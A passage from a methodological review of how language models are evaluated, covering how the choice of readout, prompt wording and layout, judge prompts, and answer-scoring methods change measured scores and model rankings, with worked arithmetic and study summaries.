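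demand gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is accuracy on the less demanding test and p₂ is accuracy on the more demanding one. If a small model scores 80 and 50 percent, its gap in log odds is 1.39. If a large one scores 95 and 85 percent, its gap is 1.21. The gap in percentage points shrinks from 30 to 10, but much of that is because scores near 100 percent have little room to differ, which log odds take into account.

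The gap shrank with size in all four tasks, although the effect was not statistically significant for the problems with a tempting answer.

| Task | Comparison | Does the gap depend on model size? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digit patterns | Production and forced choice | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Problems with a tempting answer | Production and forced choice | Not significant |
| Last word of a passage | Question and direct measurement | Yes (p = 0.005) |
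| Grammatical sentence | Question and direct measurement | Yes (p = 0.046) |

The Pythia family was an exception because its gap stayed nearly flat on most tasks. Its models had trained on 207 billion tokens, compared with 2 trillion or more for the other families whose figures are public. On the grammar question, neither the Pythia nor the OLMo models did noticeably better than chance at any size tested, so their answers did little to close the gap.

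More training had a similar effect to larger size. Hu and Frank tested OLMo 7B on digit patterns and last-word prediction at ten points in its training. The less demanding tests revealed both abilities earlier. For word prediction, scores from direct measurement soon levelled off at a high value, while scores on the question kept improving, so relying on the question would have dated the ability too late.

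The results for production and forced choice are harder to interpret because guessing helps only with forced choice. A model that knows nothing gets half of its two-way choices right but almost never writes the correct answer, so weak models would show a large gap even if they had no hidden ability. The grammar task avoids this problem, since guessing scores 50 percent with either readout, but its result is the least certain of the three significant ones. Hu and Frank used only one wording for each question, so a different wording might have changed the size of the gap.

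Forced choice is not always the easier format, either. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) tested two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, on English items. They scored 91.5 and 90.0 percent with open-ended prompts, but only 62.5 and 68.5 percent with multiple choice. The two studies set up the choice differently. Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of the answers without listing the options in the prompt. The newer study listed them, and the correct answer had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, not just the most probable of the four options.

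### FreqBLiMP and rare words

Most of this evidence came from older or smaller models. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) compared readouts on newer ones while testing whether models handle grammar as well when the words are rare. The original BLiMP uses mostly common words, so a model might do well partly because it has often seen similar phrases.

The researchers regenerated all 67 BLiMP paradigms three times, with 1,000 pairs each time, changing only the nouns, verbs and adjectives. They measured word frequency on the Zipf scale, where 3 means about once per million words and each further point means ten times as often.

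| Regime | Zipf range | Approximate frequency | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Head | 3.5–5.5 | 3 to 316 per million words | Andrea isn't avoided by Irene. | Andrea isn't responded by Irene. |
| Tail | 2.4–3.2 | Once per 4 million to 1.6 per million | All fitters are lauded by most laymen. | All fitters are toiled by most laymen. |
| Extreme tail | 1.2–2.2 | Once per 63 million to once per 6 million | These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman. | These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman. |

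Rare words made sentences much less probable but barely affected which sentence in a pair was more probable. When scored by sentence probability, the seven base models' accuracy fell by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points from the most common words (the head) to the rarest (the extreme tail). This fits the argument that comparing two sentences cancels out whatever they share.

The average loss is small because larger losses and gains partly cancel out. On the passive sentences in the table, accuracy fell by an average of 14.1 points in six of the base models. A model can reliably reject "were lolled by the gasman" only if it has learned that "loll" takes no object, and it may have seen the verb too rarely to learn this. Accuracy on agreement, which depends on word endings instead, held up or improved. It rose by 9.1 points when an attractor stood in a relative clause, probably because common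 words more often form familiar sequences that favour the wrong verb, such as "sergeants have" in "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers".

Three native English speakers checked 720 pairs from 12 paradigms, 180 of them from the original BLiMP. At least two of the three chose the intended sentence in 593 pairs (82.4 percent). Among the 540 newly generated pairs, they did so in 434 (80.4 percent). They were undecided on most of the other pairs, and a majority chose the supposedly bad sentence in only 11. White and Arase had picked eight of the 12 paradigms because models did worse on them as words became rarer, so speakers may choose the intended sentence more often across the whole dataset.

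People also struggled with rare words in those eight paradigms, answering "can't decide" 15.6 percent of the time in the head and 32.5 percent in the extreme tail. The models' accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the same items fell by 6.7 points, or by 4.2 points counting only the pairs that people supported. Ambiguous items therefore seem to explain some, but not all, of the models' decline.

### Three readouts on the same pairs

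White and Arase scored every pair in three ways. The first compares the probabilities of the two bare sentences. The framed version does the same after adding the line "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable." before each. For the yes-or-no readout, the model receives a question about each sentence separately, and the researchers calculate

P(yes) = probability of "Yes" / (probability of "Yes" + probability of "No")

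The model passes if P(yes) is higher for the good sentence than for the bad one. The table gives the average accuracy across the three regimes.

| Model | Bare sentence | Framed sentence | Yes or no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E4B, base | 77.3% | 78.8% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 78.1% | 80.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 77.9% | 79.5% | 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 74.9% | 79.2% | 79.5% |
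| Gemma-4-31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, post-trained | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, post-trained | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, post-trained | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |

Asking the models questions and comparing sentence probabilities rank Gemma-4-E4B and the post-trained Gemma-4-31B in opposite orders. Gemma-4-E4B, the smallest Gemma model tested, seems to have almost no knowledge of grammar when asked, but scores about as well as the other base models by sentence probability. Gemma-4-31B has the worst score in its column by sentence probability and the best when asked.

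Five of the seven base models also did better when asked, which seems to contradict Hu and Levy. One reason is that White and Arase compare the two values of P(yes), so a model can pass even if it would answer "Yes" to both sentences. With common words, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B ranked 80.7 percent of pairs correctly, but its P(yes) was on average only 0.05 higher for the good sentence. Someone reading its answers would probably have seen the same word for both sentences in most pairs. Dentella and colleagues scored the answers themselves, which is a stricter test.

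The average difference in P(yes) between good and bad sentences was 0.41 for the post-trained Gemma-4-31B, compared with 0.08 for its base version. Post-training therefore made the model's answers separate the two much more clearly, and it also improved the ranking. Smaller models do not always benefit. The post-trained Qwen2.5-7B reached 78.7 percent when asked, slightly below the 81.7 percent of its base version.

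### What post-training does to sentence probability

White and Arase's results are more mixed than their claim that post-training consistently lowers accuracy measured by sentence probability. Accuracy fell 18.5 points for Gemma-4-31B, the only large change, and 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-72B, but rose 1.1 points for Llama-3.1-70B.

There is a good reason to expect some effect. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives the quantity that instruction training minimises:

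loss = −Σ log P(response token | instruction, preceding response tokens)

This training rewards a model for giving high probability to a suitable response after an instruction. A test sentence on its own isn't a response to an instruction, so nothing in the formula preserves the probabilities that the base model gave to such sentences. White and Arase suggest that these probabilities may come to reflect dialogue format and other preferences from post-training instead of grammar.

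With common words, the post-trained Gemma-4-31B still assigned the good sentence a higher log probability on average, by 1.95 compared with 2.86 in the base version. Since accuracy was only 59 percent, the differences must have varied widely, with some large ones in the right direction and many in the wrong one.

A possible remedy is to place each sentence inside the chat format that the post-trained model was trained on. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, did this with agreement pairs in the 101 languages of MultiBLiMP. They also asked each model to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which of two sentences was correct. The table covers the largest model they tested from each of six families.

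| Model | Direct, base | Direct, post-trained | Asked, base | Asked, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 84.2% | 79.5% | 73.2% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 85.6% | 76.1% | 84.4% | 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 80.9% | 79.2% | 54.5% | 57.3% |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 80.4% | 78.1% | 71.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 83.5% | 82.4% | 81.9% | 80.5% |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 76.7% | 74.6% | 55.0% | 54.8% |

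Direct scores fell after post-training in every family, even with the chat format. Gemma 4 again lost the most, and it was the only one of these post-trained models that did better when asked. The others still did better by direct measurement, Llama 3.1 by 22 points. Size alone can't explain the losses, since TinyAya lost far less than Gemma 4. Developers don't publish enough about their post-training for Chen and Jumelet to identify the cause.

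They interpret the fall as a loss of grammatical competence, but this is probably not the main explanation for Gemma 4. If the model had lost the knowledge, its answers should have worsened about as much as its probabilities, but the score for its answers fell by only 2.1 points, while the direct score fell by 9.5. In FreqBLiMP, the answers of a post-trained Gemma model of the same size improved. The comparison is not very informative for Llama 3.1 and TinyAya, because their answers were already close to chance before post-training.

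The individual items show the same pattern. Under direct measurement, post-training changed Gemma 4's result from right to wrong on 14.5 percent of all items and from wrong to right on only 2.9 percent.

The post-trained model mostly lost items on which the base model's preference had been weaker. The median difference in log probability was 5.0 for the lost items and 8.0 for the items it kept. One lost item was "Many details remain to be worked out, but we will keep you advised", where the post-trained model gave "remains" a higher probability than "remain". Of the 43 English items it lost, 37 had no attractor to make them difficult. A model that answers questions about agreement well is unlikely to have lost such a simple rule.

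Results from four sizes of Gemma 3 also support Hu and Frank's finding that asking a model questions lowers its scores less as models grow. In the seven languages with the most text online, the smallest post-trained model scored 22.8 points higher when tested directly than when asked, while the largest scored 3.8 points higher. In the languages with the least text, the difference was small at every size because direct scores were already so low that asking could not reduce them much.

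Questions therefore tend to underestimate small models, especially base models when the researcher reads their answers instead of comparing probabilities of "Yes". Sentence probability can underestimate post-trained models, and it severely underestimated Gemma-4-31B. Even without post-training, large models may do better with questions than with sentence probability. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B did, and Siyuan Song and colleagues found the same for models with at least 70 billion parameters.

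This makes it hard to compare a base model with its post-trained version. Giving both the same bare sentences keeps the input constant, but only the base model has been trained mainly on text of that kind. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested whether 41 open models can track a character's mistaken belief. Its main experiment gave every model the same text to complete. Because this could have put the 21 instruction-tuned models at a disadvantage, the researchers retested them with the passage rephrased as a question, in the format each had been trained on.

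## Experiments that change only the wording of the question

Most researchers, like Hu and Frank, use a single wording for each question. In the experiments in this section, researchers change the wording or layout but try not to tell the model anything new, whereas the "yo be real" instruction gave GPT-3 new information. A model's prompt sensitivity is how much its results change when the wording or layout does.

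### Fill-in-the-blank tests of factual knowledge

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a set of facts written as sentences with a word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___". A model passed if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. This measures the model's probabilities directly, but someone still has to word the sentences. The researchers wrote one sentence pattern by hand for each relation, such as person and birthplace.

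On the largest group of facts, covering 41 relations, the larger version of BERT got 32.3 percent right. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0 percent. Petroni and colleagues knew that some patterns worked better than others, so they described the scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) reports that a more varied set of wordings raised BERT's scores significantly.

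But lower bounds are a poor basis for comparing models. If one model stores at least 39 percent of the facts and another at least 32 percent, the second may still store more. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, tested how much the wording of the question could affect such comparisons. They wrote at least five equivalent patterns for each of 32 LAMA relations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over relations.

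| Model | LAMA's wording | Worst wording | Best wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-large | 39.1% | 23.5% | 46.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 32.3% | 15.6% | 41.4% |
| BART-large | 27.7% | 16.2% | 38.9% |
| GPT2-xl | 24.2% | 11.2% | 33.5% |

RoBERTa-large scored higher with its best wordings than BERT-large did with LAMA's. Scores on single relations varied much more. When asked which languages people speak, BERT-large scored between 3.9 and 65.4 percent, depending on the wording. The ranking of the models changed with the wording on 31 of the 32 relations. On one of these, ownership, three different models scored highest across four wordings.

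Cao and colleagues attribute this to confounding. The way people usually write affects both a model's training text and the patterns researchers think of. If a pattern resembles one model's training text more than another's, the first model will score higher even if it has learned no more facts. The choice of names has a similar effect. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America".

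Their remedy is to average over wordings:

expected score = Σ P(wording) × score with that wording

Nobody knows how probable each wording is, so the researchers gave a sample of wordings equal weight, and did the same with names. They then ranked eight models on 1,000 random sets of 20 relations. When they picked a wording and a name at random each time, the most common ranking appeared in only 5.5 percent of the sets. Averaging over the sampled wordings and names raised this to 68.5 percent. The improvement shows that wording had added a lot of noise, but not that the stable ranking is correct, because averaging steadies almost any noisy measurement.

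Besides wording, training data also confounded the comparison and explained much of BERT's lead over GPT-2. LAMA's facts come largely from Wikipedia, which BERT had trained on and GPT-2 had not. After extra training on Wikipedia sentences that express those facts, GPT-2-medium's score rose from 22.6 to 33.1 percent, while BERT-large's rose only from 39.1 to 42.5 percent.

### Changes of layout and phrasing

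In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of the prompt and kept the words the same. They changed the punctuation after labels, spacing, capitalization and list numbering, so that "Passage:" might become "PASSAGE -". They measured the spread, which is the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst.

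They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. The spread persisted with larger models, post-training and more worked examples in the prompt. For GPT-3.5, they used a search that uses most of its test items on the layouts that look unusually good or bad, which made it practical to cover 320 layouts per task. The median spread was 6.4 points.

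Layout could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14 percent chance that the other model would lead by at least 2 points with a different layout. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so someone who tested only one layout would have had no reason to doubt the result.

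Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, paraphrased the instructions instead. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the paraphrases, and people removed the faulty ones, which left about 200 per task. In all, the team evaluated 20 models on 39 tasks and 6.5 million instances. To measure how well the wordings agreed about the ranking of the models, they used Kendall's W:

W = 12 × Σ(R − average R)² / (m² × (n³ − n))

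Here n is the number of models, m is the number of wordings, and R is the sum of a model's ranks over all the wordings. W is 1 if every wording gives the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter, and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

No wording was best for every model. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised Flan-T5-XL's by 46. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74 percent with its best instruction but averaged 17 percent across instructions.

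Some of these results look more like scoring failures than misunderstandings. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4 percent when asked which of two words was longer, and 70 percent when the words were in quotation marks. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so the scoring program probably rejected most of its answers to the version without quotation marks. Results varied less between wordings on the harder tasks, which may be partly because those prompts showed the expected form of the answer, although the tasks and the selection of models also differed.

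### Is the scoring to blame?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that rigid scoring causes much of the reported sensitivity to wording. There is a mild example in the earlier LAMA benchmark, where BERT-large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of" with "dogs", which counted as wrong because the answer key had "dog".

Hua and colleagues gave seven models 12 versions of the prompts for six benchmarks. They scored the answers with the usual automatic methods and with a judge model that decided whether a written answer meant the same as the reference answer. For each scoring method, they used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similar the model rankings were across wordings. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, and with four models, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.8.

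| Benchmark | Models compared | Usual scoring | Judge model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.40 or 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

For NarrativeQA, the starting figure is 0.40 in the paper's text but 0.59 in its table. The improvement is substantial either way. Individual scores also varied less. With the usual scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25 to 90 percent, and the judge model reduced the standard deviation from 28 points to half a point. On MATH, the judge made almost no difference because the usual scoring program recognises equivalent formulas.

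The multiple-choice results are harder to attribute to rigid matching. The usual method for these questions compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge read a written answer, so the way of obtaining the answer changed along with the scoring. Even with the judge, the rankings of the four open models on GPQA varied with the wording, with a correlation of only 0.50. Adding three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because models that are far apart in ability are easy to rank with any wording.

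A larger experiment supports the part of the argument about unreadable answers. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put the same questions from seven benchmarks into five "wrappers", which differed in the required answer format, such as a bare answer or JSON (a data format that programs can read). Four models produced 140,000 answers. The index is the difference between a model's accuracy with its best and worst wrappers, averaged over the benchmarks. Mehta calculated the same difference for the share of answers that the scoring program could read.

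| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in readable answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 points | 74.3 points |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

When the wrapper asked for JSON, Phi-4 usually put its answer inside a code block. The program could read only 2.8 percent of Phi-4's answers, and 0.7 percent were correct. Readability and accuracy are linked partly by definition, because unreadable answers counted as wrong. Mehta also limited every answer to 24 tokens, although one wrapper asked for reasoning before the answer. Allowing longer answers might have made the ranges much smaller.

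Whether such failures should count in a model's score depends on the score's purpose. They are weak evidence about whether Phi-4 knows school science, but a company whose software has to read the answers would want to know about them.

Other evidence shows that scoring can't explain all the variation between wordings. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested seven models that process both images and text, and used the probability of the label "unsafe" as the result, so no answer could be unreadable. The probabilities still varied from prompt to prompt, and 87 percent of the variance came from paraphrases that asked for the same output format. Models also made more errors on the inputs whose probabilities varied most.

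### Steady totals and changing answers

Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to all 12 wordings of 50 questions from each benchmark. On 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The researchers read this as evidence that wording has minimal impact, but at least one wording changed the result on more than a quarter of the questions overall and on nearly half of those from GPQA Diamond.

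A model's total score can stay the same even when many of its individual results change. Suppose a model gets questions 1 to 10 of a 100-question test wrong with one wording, and questions 11 to 20 wrong with another. It scores 90 percent both times, although 20 of its results have changed. The master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found a similar pattern in four models. One wording was rarely the best or worst for every item, and 54 percent of the variability on individual items came from how particular wordings combined with particular items.

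Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measure this directly by dividing the variance in a model's results into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item

Suppose a test has two questions, each worded four ways. A model answers the first correctly in all four wordings and the second in two. Its overall accuracy is 75 percent, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance is 0 within the first question and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 within the second, for an average of 0.125. Two-thirds of the total variance therefore comes from changing the wording. In the real tests, this share reached about half for some models. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the measured share also includes any random variation between runs and is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

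Their study covered larger models than most and compared several kinds of change. For each kind, the table gives the drop from a model's normal score to its score with the worst change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar changes | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 5.7 points |
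| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 0.0 points |

Of these models, only GPT-5 scored noticeably lower on paraphrased questions. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and a language model's tidy phrasing may make a question easier. Small drops can still matter when models have similar scores, and a single change to the prompts altered the ranking in 63 percent of cases. Newer models have since replaced both commercial models.

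In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had one model write about 20 rewordings of each problem, another check that the correct answer was unchanged, and a third judge the replies. Phi-4 scored 93.4 percent on the original wording of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but got only 38.2 percent of the problems right in every wording. It got 99.2 percent right in at least one. Across eight models and three benchmarks, the gap between those last two measures averaged 74.7 percentage points.

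Most of this gap could come from requiring 21 correct answers per problem. A model that is right 95 percent of the time, independently for each wording, has a 34 percent chance (0.95²¹) of getting an original problem and 20 rewordings all right. Phi-4's worst case is therefore compatible with an average accuracy of about 95 percent. Thakur and colleagues also conclude that rewording mostly hurts strong models and often helps weak ones. This too is largely arithmetic, since Phi-4 could gain at most 6.6 points on GSM8K but lose up to 93.4. Their results still confirm that correctness on a single problem often depends on its wording, even when a judge model scores the answers.

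Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models by how much the influence of particular words and combinations of words changed between equivalent prompts. In one of their examples, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" turned a correct choice into a wrong one. Post-trained models were less sensitive than base models, and larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones. Worked examples also reduced sensitivity. These results are consistent with Sclar and colleagues' finding that these factors do not eliminate sensitivity.

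### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge model also works from a prompt, and its verdicts might be just as sensitive to the wording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote five equivalent versions of the instructions for several grading tasks and gave them to five judge models. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and is 1 when all the verdicts match.

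They first ran the same prompt five times to measure how much the verdicts varied without rewording. Kappa was 0.89 across these runs, but across the reworded prompts it fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, or 0.40 according to the average in its table. People who graded answers with the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

The drop was smaller on the task most like the one in *Flaw or Artifact?*, grading answers against a reference. The average there was 0.47, and one judge model, GPT-oss-120B, reached 0.85. Subasic and colleagues used a five-point scale for this task, on which a 3 and a 4 count as disagreement. Hua's judge only had to decide whether two answers matched, and its verdicts agreed closely with people's. Its instructions also stayed the same while the test prompts changed, so changes in those instructions can't have hidden the differences. The result from Subasic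 and colleagues still means that researchers who use a judge should treat its prompt as part of the test.

### Opinion and personality questionnaires

Researchers have also given models questionnaires designed for people, to find out what political opinions, values or personality the models express. Wording is a harder problem here because there is no answer key. If a model gives two different answers to the same sum, at least one is wrong. But suppose it agrees that "military spending should rise" and disagrees that "the government should spend more on the armed forces". It may have had no settled answer, or it may have taken the phrasing as a hint about what the user thinks. The two statements may also differ slightly in meaning, in which case both answers could be sincere.

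Averaging a model's answers over different wordings doesn't solve the problem, because the average hides how much the answers vary. On a five-point scale, an average of 3 can come from a model that always picks the neutral option or from one that alternates between the two extremes. Reversed items, which describe the opposite trait, help a little. A model that agrees with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" probably tends to agree with statements whatever their content, so its answers should not count as evidence of a personality.

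Two papers from 2024 made the problem prominent. Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers to a political questionnaire changed with paraphrasing and with how firmly the prompt made them choose an option. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' answers to survey questions depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. Neither paper showed whether answers to factual questions would have been more stable under the same changes.

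Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, made that comparison. They used three factual datasets and three about beliefs, including the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, with models from four families. Their measure needs no answer key:

consistency = number of times the most common answer appears / number of versions of the question

A model that answers "agree" to eight of ten versions of a question has a consistency of 0.8. Average consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for questions about beliefs. Changing the order of the options had by far the largest effect on both. Without that change, the averages would be about 0.91 and 0.86.

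| What changed | Factual questions | Questions about beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few words replaced with near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Instruction paraphrased | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |

Answers to belief questions were therefore less stable, but the difference depended on the kind of change and almost disappeared for synonyms. The measure may also exaggerate the difference, because it treats a move from "agree" to "strongly agree" as a complete change of answer, just like a move from "agree" to "disagree", while factual questions don't have answers that are so close in meaning. Even so, a question's layout has no bearing on the opinion it asks about, so an answer that changes with the layout is weak evidence that the model holds that opinion.

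Subasic and colleagues found a similar pattern in judge models, whose verdicts were more stable when they checked facts against a source than when they rated how interesting or helpful a reply was.

### What to report

An invented example shows why a single score is not enough. Two models take the same test in five wordings.

| Wording | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 67% | +3 |
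| 2 | 74% | 68% | +6 |
| 3 | 58% | 66% | −8 |
| 4 | 72% | 69% | +3 |
| 5 | 66% | 65% | +1 |
| Mean | 68% | 67% | +1 |
| Range | 16 points | 4 points | |

A researcher who used only wording 3 would report that B is 8 points better, and one who used only wording 2 would report that A is 6 points better. A scores higher on four of the five wordings, but its mean lead is only 1 point. If the five wordings are a random sample of reasonable ones, the standard error of that lead is about 2.4 points, so the test does not show which model is better on average. Kendall's W for these results is 0.36, so W can be low even when most wordings agree on which model is better.

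The better choice depends on how people will use the model. If a developer will put one fixed prompt into a product, Mizrahi and colleagues recommend comparing the best scores, which favours A by 74 to 69. The developer should confirm the chosen prompt on new items, because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. If users will phrase their own questions, the mean matters more, and a cautious developer might prefer B because its score never falls below 65 percent.

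The researcher also needs to compare these ranges with the noise floor, the variation that occurs when nothing has changed. Suppose they run wording 1 five times, and each model's scores vary by 4 points. A's range of 16 points is well above this, so wording probably affects A. B's range of 4 points is no larger than its noise floor, so it provides no evidence that wording affects B. In Mehta's experiment, five runs of the same prompt produced more than one answer in 42.3 percent of cases. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this noise, but Subasic's judges still disagreed occasionally at a temperature very close to zero.

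A report should therefore give the exact prompts, including the judge's if there is one, and the score for each wording. It should also say how many wordings the researchers tried and how they chose them, because the range of scores tends to grow with the number of wordings. For scores that follow a normal distribution, the expected range is about 2.3 standard deviations with five wordings and 3.7 with twenty. For the same reason, researchers should measure the noise floor with as many runs as there are wordings. Mehta also recommends reporting the share of answers that the scoring program could read.

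*AlienBench* (2026), which measures the originality of models' descriptions of alien creatures, compares its original prompt with five rewordings by how similarly they rank the models and how much the scores change. Both comparisons are necessary because a wording that lowered every model's score by 10 points would leave the ranking intact but make the scores incomparable with those from another study. One rewording also says that the creature "evolved" on its planet, and readers who can see the prompts can judge whether that is still the same question.

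## How an answer in words is turned into a score

Scoring can also introduce errors after the model has answered. Suppose that B is the correct option and a model replies, "The answer is B. Option A ignores friction, and C and D use the wrong units." A person would mark this correct, but a program that looks for the last letter mentioned would record D. A program that compares the probabilities of the four letters as the first word of the reply does not use the written reply at all, and could record any of them.

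### Reading only the first token

Many benchmarks score multiple-choice questions by the first token. The software compares how probable "A", "B", "C" and "D" are as the start of the reply and records the most probable letter as the model's answer. This takes little compute and always produces an answer that can be scored. But a post-trained model may begin with "Sure" or a refusal, and the letters' probabilities at that point may be poor predictors of the answer it goes on to give.

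Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the first-token choices of six post-trained models differed from their written answers. For Llama2-7b-Chat, the two differed up to 66.2 percent of the time on opinion questions. On MMLU, they differed on 51.4 percent of questions, and the model scored 34.9 percent when graded by first token but 41.0 percent when graded by written answer. For each of the three Mistral models, the two MMLU scores were within one percentage point of each other.

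Those models are now outdated, but *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in Qwen3 models from 2025. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right. The permitted answers were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The models usually answered the quoted question before making the forecast. In one case, "A" had a probability of almost 1 as the first token, and the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about five trillionths.

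The scorer still returned a forecast, because it rescales the permitted answers' probabilities so that they add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.000003 and 0.000001 become 75 and 25 percent, which look like a confident preference. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted the readers' success no better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.493.

Guo and colleagues corrected this by starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number had to come next. The AUROC rose to 0.615, but the forecasts were still poor, with a slightly larger squared error than a constant forecast of 50 percent.

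They recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling. A low total is a warning, but the score can still be useful. In another test, the models judged whether their own trivia answers were true. "True" and "False" were both extremely improbable as the next token, yet comparing their probabilities predicted correctness well, with an AUROC of 0.860. Researchers therefore also need to test whether the score predicts what it is supposed to.

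### Preferences for letters and positions

A model may favour an option because of its letter or its place in the list. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, measured this by rotating the options until each had appeared once in every position. If a model always chooses the same option, its choices fall equally often on each letter. Any unevenness must therefore come from questions on which its choice changes:

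unevenness of all answers = share of questions whose answer changes × unevenness of the answers to those questions

Unevenness here is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. Suppose one model changes its answer on 40 percent of four-option questions, and on those it picks A 55 percent of the time and the other three letters equally often. Another model changes its answer on only 16 percent, but always picks A on those. Both have an overall unevenness of 0.069, although the first is much less stable and the second prefers A much more strongly.

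Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. On the benchmarks with at least three options, accuracy varied by an average of 16.7 percentage points depending on which letter the correct answer had. They compared two corrections. One estimates the model's preference for each letter from a small sample of questions and divides it out. The other presents the options in one order and in reverse, then multiplies each option's two probabilities.

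| Correction | Range in accuracy | Model pairs whose ranking changes | Change in accuracy | Change in questions always answered wrongly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| Divide out letter preference | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Combine with reversed order | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| Both | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

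Only the reversed order made the rankings noticeably more stable, partly because it led the model to choose the same wrong option every time. A model can therefore become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

Larger models are less affected by the order of the answer options. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling changed the results of frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on 0.5 to 6.2 percent of questions. Small models' results changed on 25 to 30 percent, but their total scores hardly moved because about as many answers became right as became wrong.

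### Several wordings of one answer

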